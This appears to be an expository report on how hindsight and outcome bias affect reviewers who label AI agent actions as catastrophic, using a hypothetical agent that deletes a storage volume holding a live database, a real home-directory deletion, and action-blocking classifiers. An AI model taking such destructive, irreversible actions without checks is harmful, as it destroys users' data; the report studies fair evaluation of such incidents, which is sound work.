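# Hindsight and outcome bias in labeling AI agent actions as catastrophic

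## The labels, the two biases and the question of reasonableness

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are two errors that people make when they judge a decision after learning how it turned out. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s and outcome bias since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge other people, such as surgeons, managers or defendants in court. The same situation now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or changing records. If an agent deletes something it should have kept, for example, someone may read the record of what it did and judge one of its actions unsafe, unreasonable or catastrophic. A post-incident label is a judgment of this kind that is stored for training, blocking or rule-making. The person who writes the label usually already knows the outcome, so the label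 may reflect the agent's luck rather than its choice.

### What the reviewer reads

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads its instructions and the information gathered so far, writes out its reasoning, and calls a tool, such as a shell command or a database query. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), these loops run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

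The log is the record of that loop. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what it contains for the model itself: the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning and planned actions, and the final actions and outputs. They also want timestamps and identifiers stored with these. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, add permissions, which are what the agent had authority to do. In OpenClaw, the agent that *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines forensically, each tool call leaves one entry with the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments, and another with the output, an error flag and a timestamp. An investigator builds a timeline from these entries.

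In one respect, an agent's records are better evidence than most human decisions leave behind, because they may include the agent's written reasoning word for word, while people have to reconstruct their reasons from memory. But that reasoning may also be missing. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that the only record of an autonomous agent's reasoning is whatever the surrounding software captured. The EU's AI Act requires logging, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify which fields to record for tool calls. Even when the reasoning is recorded, it doesn't always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge.

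Because a log runs in time order, a reviewer can cut it off just before the action being judged. What remains is the decision-time record. Judging the action from that record alone is called ex ante judgment, and judging it with knowledge of the outcome is called ex post judgment. A review is blinded if the reviewer gets only the decision-time record and hasn't learned the outcome some other way. Cutting logs like this is practical. The training set in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) began with 78 snapshots of agent runs, each frozen after the user's last request and before the agent's next action. Two were dropped because the harm had already been done by that point.

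Ezell and colleagues write that incidents can be reported by users, testers who attack systems on purpose, and companies that build on another firm's model. Developers and deployers may hold logs that none of these reporters can see, and a reporter without the logs has to rely on the visible damage. One user, lasertiger, posted a public complaint, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, whose title puts the cost at more than $10,000.

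Even with full access, reading an agent's log is laborious. The log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes most of them as irrelevant to any given failure. That is a reason to give the job to a model reviewer, a language model that judges or diagnoses an agent's actions. But having to search for the relevant entries can also bias any reviewer, human or model, because nobody can identify them without knowing what the failure was. A reviewer who skims for them has therefore used the outcome to choose the evidence before judging anything.

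### Where the label goes

A label may become a training example. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer and uses a detector to check for a forbidden event after every action. If the detector finds one, it labels the entire run unsafe, and the run's safety reward, a number that training tries to raise, is set to zero. These labels come from an automatic check, but the verdict of a person who reads the log after an accident could enter training in the same form. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid actions that destroy data, according to the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model.

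Or the label may help to build a classifier, a second model that inspects an action before it runs and blocks it or lets it through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier. The company keeps an internal log of its coding agent's misbehavior. It also collected 52 labeled actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic used the 52 to tune the classifier's first stage and to measure the whole system, which let 17% of them through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is now the default on most of the company's paid plans, so a few dozen labels can affect many users. *StepShield* (2026) builds a larger dataset from 127 incident patterns, some from its team's own observations of deployed agents and others from security catalogs and the AI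 Incident Database. Each pattern records the agent's legitimate task, the violation, and the smallest action that counts as the violation.

The last use is a fixed rule. The default instructions for Anthropic's classifier contain more than twenty block rules, including one against mass deletion of cloud storage. A rule states what must not be done, but it leaves out most of the details of any case that prompted it, including what the agent knew or had checked at the time.

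### One deletion, four questions

In a hypothetical case, a company tells its agent to cut the storage bill. The agent lists the company's storage volumes (virtual disks), finds one that the inventory marks as temporary, and deletes it. The volume turns out to hold the live order database, which has no backup. An engineer had moved the database there in the spring without updating the inventory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a similar real case. A model tried to set up a temporary directory but deleted the user's home directory instead, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

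A reviewer reads the log the next morning and labels the deletion "catastrophic". The word describes how severe the outcome was. Anyone who later uses the label to train or constrain an agent may easily take it to mean that the decision was also unreasonable, which the label does not establish. Judging the deletion involves four separate questions.

The deletion did severe harm. If there had been a nightly backup, it would have caused only an hour's inconvenience, and the agent's log up to the deletion would have been the same.

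How likely was the harm on the decision-time record? Suppose the inventory has a known error rate, and one in a thousand volumes marked temporary is really in use. Then the chance was 0.1%. It was 0.1% before the deletion and it is the right figure for that moment still, however the morning went. (A classifier might have to judge with less than the agent had. Anthropic's sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of tools, so an inventory entry that the agent had looked up would be invisible to it.)

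In this report, an action is unreasonable if it was a poor choice given what the agent knew or could readily have checked at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". We judge a bet by its stakes and its odds. Suppose that deleting a volume saves $600 a year but has a 0.001 chance of destroying a live database, a loss of $200,000. The expected loss from deleting it unchecked is 0.001 × $200,000, or $200. If the only way to check was for an engineer to spend half a day tracing the volume, at $400, then deleting it unchecked was reasonable, even if the database was lost. If a one-second command would have shown which machines were using the volume, the agent accepted a $200 expected loss to avoid a trivial check, and the deletion was unreasonable.

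The action would have been just as unreasonable if the volume had been empty. It would then have been a near miss, a risky action that happened to do no harm, and quite possibly nobody would have opened the log. The OECD's definitions, which Ezell and colleagues reproduce, also distinguish these cases by their results. An AI incident involves harm, while an event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard.

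In the case as described, the agent's action caused the harm. But if a scheduled job wiped every volume marked temporary at midnight, the agent's deletion at five in the afternoon would have deprived the company of seven hours of use, since the wrong mark would have led to the loss of the database anyway. Lawyers separate the question of causation from that of reasonableness. A company may fail despite what its director did, and Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, a study of how legal professionals judge company directors after a bankruptcy, note that legal systems generally require both negligence and a causal link to the damage before a director is liable.

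### Two biases, two routes

Hindsight bias distorts judgments of likelihood. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as believing, after learning that something happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff gave the first experimental evidence for it in 1975. In the volume case, a reviewer working from the decision-time record might put the chance of live data at one in a thousand. A reviewer who knows about the lost orders might read the same entries and put it at one in twenty. The expected loss is then $10,000, so the half-day check looks worthwhile and the deletion looks reckless. The second reviewer reasons correctly from the odds to the verdict but starts with the wrong odds.

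Outcome bias is rating the same decision worse because it turned out badly, when the outcome adds no relevant information. It can occur even when the reviewer doesn't misjudge the probability. For example, two reviewers may be told that the error rate is one in a thousand, and both accept it. One learns that the volume was empty and rates the deletion as sensible housekeeping, while the other learns that it held the orders and rates the deletion as poor judgment. Both still accept the same error rate. Baron and Hershey drew two arrows from the outcome to the evaluation, one passing through the judged probability and one direct. To isolate the direct effect, they told their subjects the probabilities, and they still found an effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) set out to replicate this finding with 692 people.

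Giving reviewers a reliable error rate should considerably reduce hindsight bias, because they no longer have to estimate the probability of failure with the outcome already in mind. It does not reduce outcome bias, the direct effect of the outcome on how they judge the action. Most incident reviewers will have no such error rate, so both biases can affect their judgments. Baron and Hershey expected the two together to distort evaluations more than either would alone.

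Experiments measure an outcome effect, which is the difference in judgments between a good and a bad ending, whether or not that difference is an error. Calling the effect a bias also assumes that the ending gave the judge no relevant information, which is sometimes false. The size of the effect also depends on the design. Each person sees one ending in a between-subjects design, but sees both and can compare them in a within-subjects design. Baron and Hershey warn that the within-subjects design shrinks the effect, since people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. An incident reviewer has one log with one ending, which is much closer to the between-subjects case.

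Blank, Nestler and colleagues argue in *How many hindsight biases are there?* that the term "hindsight bias" covers three partly independent phenomena. Roese and Vohs arrange these as levels but acknowledge that the evidence for the levels is sparse. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"), which researchers detect by comparing what people recall with what they wrote down at the time. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen the event coming, which researchers measure by asking people to rate how predictable it was.

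Memory distortion hardly applies to the reviewer in the volume case, who made no forecast before the deletion. It may apply to the engineer who granted the agent its permissions and now recalls having had doubts. The reviewer is more likely to see the deletion as inevitable, because the mark had been wrong since the spring and something was going to clear that volume sooner or later. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the agent could have known, since an event can be inevitable without anyone involved being able to foresee it.

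Foreseeability is the harmful part of hindsight bias here, because the definition of an unreasonable action depends on it. A reviewer who overestimates what the agent could have foreseen will mistake a reasonable risk for a careless one. Strohmaier and colleagues also consider foreseeability the most relevant part for law, and Roese and Vohs explain that in many countries a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. In the psychologists' measure, people rate what "I" could have predicted, but a reviewer has to judge what a piece of software could have predicted from the text in front of it. A reviewer who has worked at the company for years knows that its inventory is unreliable, but the agent had that information only if it was in the decision-time record or one quick query away from it.

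According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained in hindsight is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but it can mislead when they apply it to a past decision-maker who lacked it. The company can therefore learn from the accident without concluding that the agent chose badly. It should correct its inventory now, and it might sensibly stop the agent from deleting anything marked temporary until someone has done so. A post-incident label is hard to place in this distinction because it records a judgment of a past action and then shapes future ones.

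## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

A bad outcome can be good evidence of a bad decision, depending on what else the judge knows. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992), the psychologists who demonstrated outcome bias, criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias at all. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, quotes their rule that the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge.

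Baron and Hershey sorted the information about a decision by who holds it. Only the decision-maker has Actor Information, only the judge has Judge Information, and both have Joint Information. The outcome is Judge Information, and the judge can legitimately use it only as a clue to Actor Information. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. But if the judge already has everything the decision-maker had, there is no Actor Information left to infer from the outcome.

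Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron were relying on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of this fallacy is arguing that because careless decisions cause harm and harm occurred, the decision must have been careless. That conclusion doesn't follow, but harm can still make carelessness more likely. How much more likely depends on how common careless decisions are and how often careless and careful decisions each lead to harm.

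### The calculation without a log

Suppose agents take 1,000 actions and 200 of them are careless. Harm follows 10% of the careless actions and 1% of the careful ones, so 20 careless actions and 8 careful ones end badly. If a reviewer knows only that an action ended badly, the chance that it was careless is 20/28, or about 71%, up from 20% before the reviewer heard about the harm.

*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), an essay on when courts should consider outcomes, uses the odds form of Bayes's rule, which gives the same answer faster. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the chance of harm after a careless action divided by the chance after a careful one, here 10% over 1%, or 10. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance that the action was careless.

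The answer depends on both the ratio and the share of actions that are careless. If harm followed 2% of careless actions instead of 10%, the ratio would be 2 and the chance of carelessness after harm would be only 33%. If the ratio stayed at 10 but only 2% of actions were careless, the chance would be about 17%. Most harm would then follow careful actions, because nearly all actions would be careful. Lipshitz's complaint is a strong one against a reviewer who infers carelessness from harm without any idea of these rates.

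A good outcome is much weaker evidence about a decision than a bad one. In the original example, 972 actions end without harm, and 180 of them are careless. Knowing that an action ended without harm lowers the chance that it was careless only from 20% to 18.5%, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about whether an agent is careful from a run without harm.

### What the log changes

The 71% is right for somebody who knows only that there was damage, but an incident reviewer usually has the log as well. In the previous section's example of the deleted storage volume, suppose that "careless" means deleting it without running the one-second command that lists the machines using it. The log shows whether the agent ran the command. If it didn't, the deletion was careless. If it did, and the command wrongly reported no machines, the deletion was one of the 8 careful actions that ended badly. The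 reviewer can tell from the log alone whether the deletion was careless, so learning about the lost orders should not change that judgment.

In symbols, let *R* be a complete record of what the agent knew, what it could readily have checked, and what it did. By definition, whether the action was unreasonable depends on *R* alone, so

P(unreasonable | *R*, harm) = P(unreasonable | *R*).

Sanchirico describes the outcome as a proxy for what the defendant knew. If a court could fully determine what the defendant knew by other means, the outcome would have "no incremental informational value".

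No log is complete in this sense, because logs don't record the checks that the agent could have run but didn't. The reviewer has to supply them, and knowing the outcome can bias which ones come to mind. Anyone who knows that the volume held the order database can immediately name the command that would have revealed it. But whether a check was worth running doesn't depend on what it would in fact have found.

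An outcome can also be fair evidence when the log has an ordinary gap. Suppose the output of one query is missing, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that it warned the volume was in use. If harm follows 10% of deletions made after such a warning and 1% of the rest, learning of the harm should raise the reviewer's estimate from 5% to about 34%. That large increase is fair, but it is also a good reason to recover the missing output, which would show whether the agent was warned.

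In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a court case Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The majority of the appeals court held that the jury shouldn't hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known this when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description. I think the dissenters were right if the jury had only disputed testimony about the movement. If clear footage had shown the driver's hand, jurors could have judged the movement for themselves, and the search result would have added nothing.

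Even when an outcome is fair evidence about a decision, it can be weak evidence. Sanchirico illustrates this with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, privately shows one ball from it to a first group, and puts the ball back. The experimenter then draws a red ball from the same urn and shows it to both the first group and a second group. The second group should now think it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one. That makes the chance that the private ball was red 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, up from 50%. Nobody would need this estimate if the first group had shown its ball.

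### Hedden's defense of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the argument further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), arguing that hindsight bias is often perfectly rational. By Hedden's definition, people show hindsight bias if learning that an event happened makes them more confident that the earlier evidence strongly supported it. Formally, P(*ES* > *t* | *H*) > P(*ES* > *t*), where *H* is the event, *ES* is the degree to which the decision-maker's evidence supported it, and *t* is some threshold.

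Part of the case for considering the outcome is, again, that reviewers lack some of the evidence the decision-maker had. A long-time railroad employee has seen things that no briefing for jurors can convey. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment suggests that what the employee saw pointed toward a derailment. This argument would not apply if reviewers had a complete log of what the decision-maker saw.

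Hedden argues that people can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives exposed people a 0.999 chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If the analyst thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right, and then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, Bayes's rule raises confidence in the 0.999 version from 50% to 99.9%. The analyst now has a better idea of what the same data supported.

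Learning the outcome can also change how a reviewer reads an agent's log. Suppose a reviewer can't tell whether the entries about the storage volume implied a risk of one in a thousand or one in twenty, and considers the two equally likely. After the loss, the reviewer should be about 98% confident in one in twenty. A reviewer who had given that reading only a 1% chance should now give it about 34%. So a large shift after the fact may be sound reasoning, depending on how unsure the reviewer was beforehand, but that is hard to judge once the reviewer knows the outcome.

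Hedden argues that people can properly use an outcome to judge what the evidence supported, because they are not perfect reasoners. Hedden suggests that even a perfect reasoner might learn from the outcome, since they should allow for having made a mistake somewhere, but the point about imperfect reasoners matters more for anyone reading a long log. Hedden concedes that people may shift their judgments too far, or shift them to protect their self-esteem, but still warns that efforts to debias jurors may be a step in the wrong direction. Sanchirico similarly worries that if people underuse the fair inference from outcomes, the bias may be making up the difference, and removing it would leave them less accurate.

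The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends even the "I knew it all along" form of the bias. It argues that people who are unsure what they thought before the event, and who trust their own judgment, should take the event as a sign that they half expected it. Sanchirico considers this form plainly irrational and defends only inferences about what other people knew.

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (Gerken 2024) is the main reply to Hedden. Gerken restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognize them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. On this view there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey's experiments support Gerken, because subjects knew that 8% of patients die from the operation and so had little reason to doubt what the evidence supported. Sanchirico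 objects that subjects may still have imagined that the physician knew something about the particular patient. But the outcome also affected ratings when the decision was made by the patient, who has no medical training.

Gerken seems right that the biases exist. Hedden's argument bears more on their size, especially in studies that leave people to estimate the risk themselves. Some of the effect measured in those studies may come from people reasonably inferring the risk from the outcome.

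### A larger risk than anyone knew

Much of the confusion about hindsight comes from treating two inferences as one. After the database is lost, the company should trust its inventory less. The single loss should change its estimate of the inventory's error rate a good deal if nobody had ever audited the inventory, but hardly at all if a recent audit of thousands of volumes had put the rate at one in a thousand. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. You learn something about a deck of unknown composition by drawing from it, but you learn nothing about an ordinary deck by drawing from it with replacement.

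Sanchirico allows the further inference that a decision-maker should have known about the higher risk only if the decision-maker was in a position to know. A manufacturer that designed and tested a product usually was. An agent that read the inventory for the first time that afternoon was in that position only if it had access to a sign of the problem, such as a "last updated" date from the previous year.

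Kneer and Machery (2019) note in *No luck for moral luck* that criminal law and most of ethics define negligence by the probability before the event. They argue that it may be rational to assign an accident a higher probability once it has happened, but that this alone doesn't make it rational to call the person more negligent.

People seem to let a bad outcome affect how they judge the decision-maker's reasons, as well as how likely they think the outcome was. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) told participants about a farmer who spent the flood-protection budget on new kitchens for the farm's workers. They asked how likely a flood had objectively been and, separately, whether the farmer had had good reasons to expect none. Participants who read that a flood had killed three people gave answers less favorable to the farmer on both questions,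 even though they had also read that nobody saw the downpour coming.

The standard changes for later agents once their instructions include a warning about the inventory. It would then be unreasonable for them to make the same deletion without checking.

### Moral luck

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether luck can affect how much blame someone deserves. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams gave it its modern form in the 1970s. Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, describes two drivers who each drink too much, skid on similar ice and hit a tree. One does no serious damage, while the other injures a child who was playing in the snow. Under the control principle, people are responsible only for what they control, so the two drivers deserve equal blame. Many philosophers still report a strong intuition that the second driver deserves more, but most people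 who see both outcomes side by side judge such pairs alike.

Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, gives arguments for and against letting luck affect blame. If luck excuses us, it may excuse us from nearly everything, since we choose neither our characters nor most of the situations we face. Another argument treats wrongdoing as a lottery in which someone who knowingly takes a risk accepts the heavier penalty if harm results. On the other side, both drivers made the same choice and imposed the same risk, and opponents of moral luck hold that control over a choice differs in kind from control over what follows. Criminal law often lets luck affect punishment anyway. Skoczeń describes an Indiana man who stabbed his uncle, repented and rushed him to the hospital. The uncle survived, so the nephew could seek a lighter sentence for having prevented the death.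 If the uncle had died, most American states would have given the nephew no such credit for the same effort.

A reviewer can label an agent's action without resolving this dispute. The lottery argument is about what penalty is fair, and the penalty doesn't change how good the choice was. Baron and Hershey also accept that it can make sense to punish by the severity of the outcome, partly because it is hard to find out what people knew. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* argues on consequentialist grounds that judging by results sometimes gets the best performance, but that judging by expected value is better when one has strong prior knowledge or when repeated trial and error isn't an option. These arguments are about which incentives work, whereas the label "unreasonable" is a judgment of the choice itself.

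Levy's own solution is that we use harm as a proxy for mental states. Blame evolved to protect cooperation, which required identifying people who would defect again, and that depended on what they wanted and believed. Because those states are partly hidden, and a wrongdoer has reason to pass off a deliberate act as an accident, people relied on harm as a sign of them. When we read about the two drivers, we accept that their attitudes were the same, but the evolved response still leads us to attribute a worse attitude to the one who hurt the child. Levy concludes that more reliable evidence about mental states should override the proxy.

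Critics answer that the intuition persists even when the story supplies every relevant fact, and even when people judge themselves and need no proxy. Levy replies that the response is automatic and isn't affected by such information, much as one would expect of an evolved mechanism. Levy admits that this is speculative. It also makes the theory hard to test, because the theory predicts that the intuition will survive correction. But the advice to prefer direct evidence over a proxy doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation.

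### Whether an agent's log can replace the proxy

Most of the reasons for using the outcome as a proxy for the quality of a decision don't apply to an agent with a full log. The software around the model records what the model read and did, before anyone knows the outcome. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is less trustworthy. If the model's input already shows that the database was lost when someone asks why it deleted the volume, hindsight can bias its answer too.

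The agent's written reasoning is harder to assess, since it may not match the process that produced the action. If the agent writes that the inventory may be out of date and then deletes the volume anyway, that is good evidence that it considered the risk. If it doesn't mention the risk, that is much weaker evidence that it failed to consider it, since the model may have taken a warning into account without writing about it. A tool output in the log shows only that the text was available to the model.

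A reviewer can judge whether a deletion was reasonable largely without the agent's reasoning. A clear warning in a tool output counts against the deletion whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The reasoning matters more for finding out why the agent failed or whether it meant to do harm.

The outcome also can't show how the model reasoned when its written reasoning is unreliable. Suppose the log contains every tool output, including a warning, but the reviewer can't tell whether the model ignored the warning or weighed it and went ahead. The engineer had moved the database onto the volume months earlier, so given the same inputs and the same deletion, the loss was equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the loss doesn't help the reviewer tell which happened. The loss can be evidence about a missing tool output, because the output's contents may have depended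 on what was on the volume.

Even a perfect log would omit what a model knows from training, such as how often inventories go stale, unless the model writes it down. If the same version of the model is still available, a reviewer can investigate this knowledge in a way that is impossible with a person. The reviewer can give the model the decision-time record many times and count how often it checks the volume before deleting it. The reviewer can also ask the model how far it would trust the inventory, without including anything about the orders in its input.

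## Experiments with lay judges

Most measurements of hindsight bias and outcome bias come from students and online volunteers. These participants read a short story about a decision, then rate the decision or estimate how likely its result was. The experimenter randomly assigns each person an ending, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the ending.

### Estimating the odds afterwards

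Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, set the pattern for later experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and divided 100% probability among four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The proportional rise was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, so the bias may be a particular concern when people judge rare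 accidents.

The ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. According to one of the twelve facts in the account, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact the most relevant of the twelve, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it below average. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they still overestimated how much they would have known.

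Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect than the British victory suggests. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies of hindsight bias and found an average correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. With a *d* of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't.

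Attempts to replicate the original result have been mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 people, successfully replicated the second experiment, and the other two failed. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that the effect can even reverse. People rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcome than before, although their memories of their own forecasts shifted toward the outcome as usual. This complicates applying the research to AI agents, because foreseeability matters most when judging an agent's action.

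Some of the classic gap may also come from how people understand the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave that outcome a 58.9% chance on average. When the experimenters then asked the same people to judge as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight effect. People may use everything they know when asked how likely something was, unless the question clearly rules that out.

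### The same operation with two endings

The main experiment on outcome bias avoids part of this problem by stating the risk. In Baron and Hershey's best-known case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation to relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision is to operate, and the operation either succeeds or fails. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, who each rated 15 medical decisions with varying endings. For physicians' decisions, the effect was *d* = 0.53, but with so few people the plausible range was 0.06 to 0.99.

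The preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave each of its 692 participants one version of this case. Participants had to correctly answer a question about the death rate before rating the decision, so they all knew it was 8%. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). The patient's decision averaged 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure (*d* = 0.77).

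The average rating stayed above zero even after a failure, so people on the whole still thought the decision was more right than wrong. But they disagreed much more after a failure, when the standard deviation of the ratings of physicians' decisions was 1.55, compared with 0.84 after a success. If incident reviewers behave similarly, bad outcomes will make their labels less consistent as well as harsher.

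The replication had no group that read the case without an ending, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from failure lowering the ratings and how much from success raising them. Both effects would matter for labels, because labelers can overlook a near miss when success makes a risky decision look better.

When asked, most participants said they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 of the 705 who finished the survey said they probably or definitely should not, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The group is too small for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that believing outcomes shouldn't count doesn't prevent the bias.

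Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, got a similar result with a much larger sample. They gave a version of the physician's case to 2,058 Americans as part of a long survey. Participants' ratings of the decision averaged 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. About four weeks later the same people read the same versions again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

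The two versions stated different risks. People who read about the success were told that 8% of patients die from the operation, while those who read about the death were told that 2% do. The physician whose patient died had therefore made the safer choice, but people rated that decision worse. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, a man of 55 can expect 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years at the higher risk and 0.98 × 15, or 14.7, at the lower one, compared with 10 without the operation.

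That makes the direction of the effect more convincing, since a reader who cared only about the stated odds would have preferred the decision that ended in death. But the survey is a poor measure of the effect's size, because the gap (a *d* of roughly 0.6) combines the effect of the outcome with an effect of the risk that should work against it. The replication used a risk of 8% in both versions, so it gives a better estimate of the size.

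### A precaution before and after the flood

An incident reviewer often has to decide whether the agent should have taken some precaution, such as checking a storage volume before deleting it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, put this kind of question to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their scenario, a city has built a drawbridge that it doesn't use in winter. The city could hire an operator to watch the weather through the winter and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood, but this would be fairly expensive.

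Each student listened to about half an hour of testimony, recorded by actors and accompanied by slides. One group heard it as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard it as a trial. In this version, the city had decided not to hire an operator, a barge and blocks of ice had jammed under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing the city. These students decided whether the flood had been probable enough that the city should have hired someone.

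All the groups applied a rule associated with the American judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The storage-volume example used the same comparison, between a $400 check and a $200 expected loss. The rule gave the students a threshold probability, so their verdict depended on whether they thought the chance of a flood was above it.

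In Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of students deciding before the flood favored hiring the operator, while 56.9% of those judging at a trial after it said the city should have done so. With 76 students in total, those figures correspond to 6 of 25 and 29 of 51, so the 33-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. Students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability.

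Some of the 51 students at the trial formed a third group, whom the judge also told to recognize the influence of hindsight and to consider the other ways things could have turned out, as the city had to. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the students who heard no warning. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but there was no sign that the warning came close to removing the effect.

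Kamin and Rachlinski's study resembles labeling more closely than the operation studies do, because its students had to give a yes-or-no verdict. But its result also has more possible explanations besides bias. Spending public money on an operator is a different decision from compensating a baker, and people may approach a hearing and a trial differently. The students also weren't told how likely a flood was, so those who learned that one had happened had some reason to raise their estimates. The study can't separate this reasonable inference from bias.

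### From probability to blame

Kneer and Skoczeń separately measured the steps by which a higher estimate of risk can lead to a harsher verdict. In their first experiment, 169 people read about a farmer who spent the flood-protection budget on kitchens. The story ended with either a harmless season or a fatal flood. Participants then answered questions about probability, negligence, blame and punishment, in that order.

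When the story ended in a flood, people thought a flood had been more likely. The ending shifted ratings of the objective chance of a flood by 0.66, and ratings of whether the farmer had good reasons to expect no flood by 0.78. People who thought she had less reason for confidence were more inclined to agree that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which was the study's measure of negligence. The ending shifted negligence ratings by 0.61. People who thought her more negligent also blamed her more, and the ending shifted blame by 0.70.

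Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis to test whether these steps were connected. This statistical method estimates how much of an effect remains after accounting for the answers in between. Once they accounted for answers about the farmer's reasons and her negligence, the ending had no significant effect on blame. So people mostly seem to reason sensibly from risk to negligence and from negligence to blame, but they start from a risk estimate that the ending has inflated. The reviewer who put the chance of live data on the storage volume at one in twenty would be making the same mistake.

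The ending shifted punishment by 1.18, the largest effect in the experiment, but only about a third of that came through judgments of probability and negligence. The rest was direct, so people wanted a heavier punishment after the deaths, beyond any change in how negligent they thought the farmer was. A second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, gave much the same pattern.

Mediation analysis can't establish which judgment came first. The psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, a rival theory, holds that people blame the unlucky person straight away and then adjust their views of negligence to justify the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń's results are easier to explain if people judge probability first, because fixing the probability with an expert's testimony also removed the significant difference in negligence judgments.

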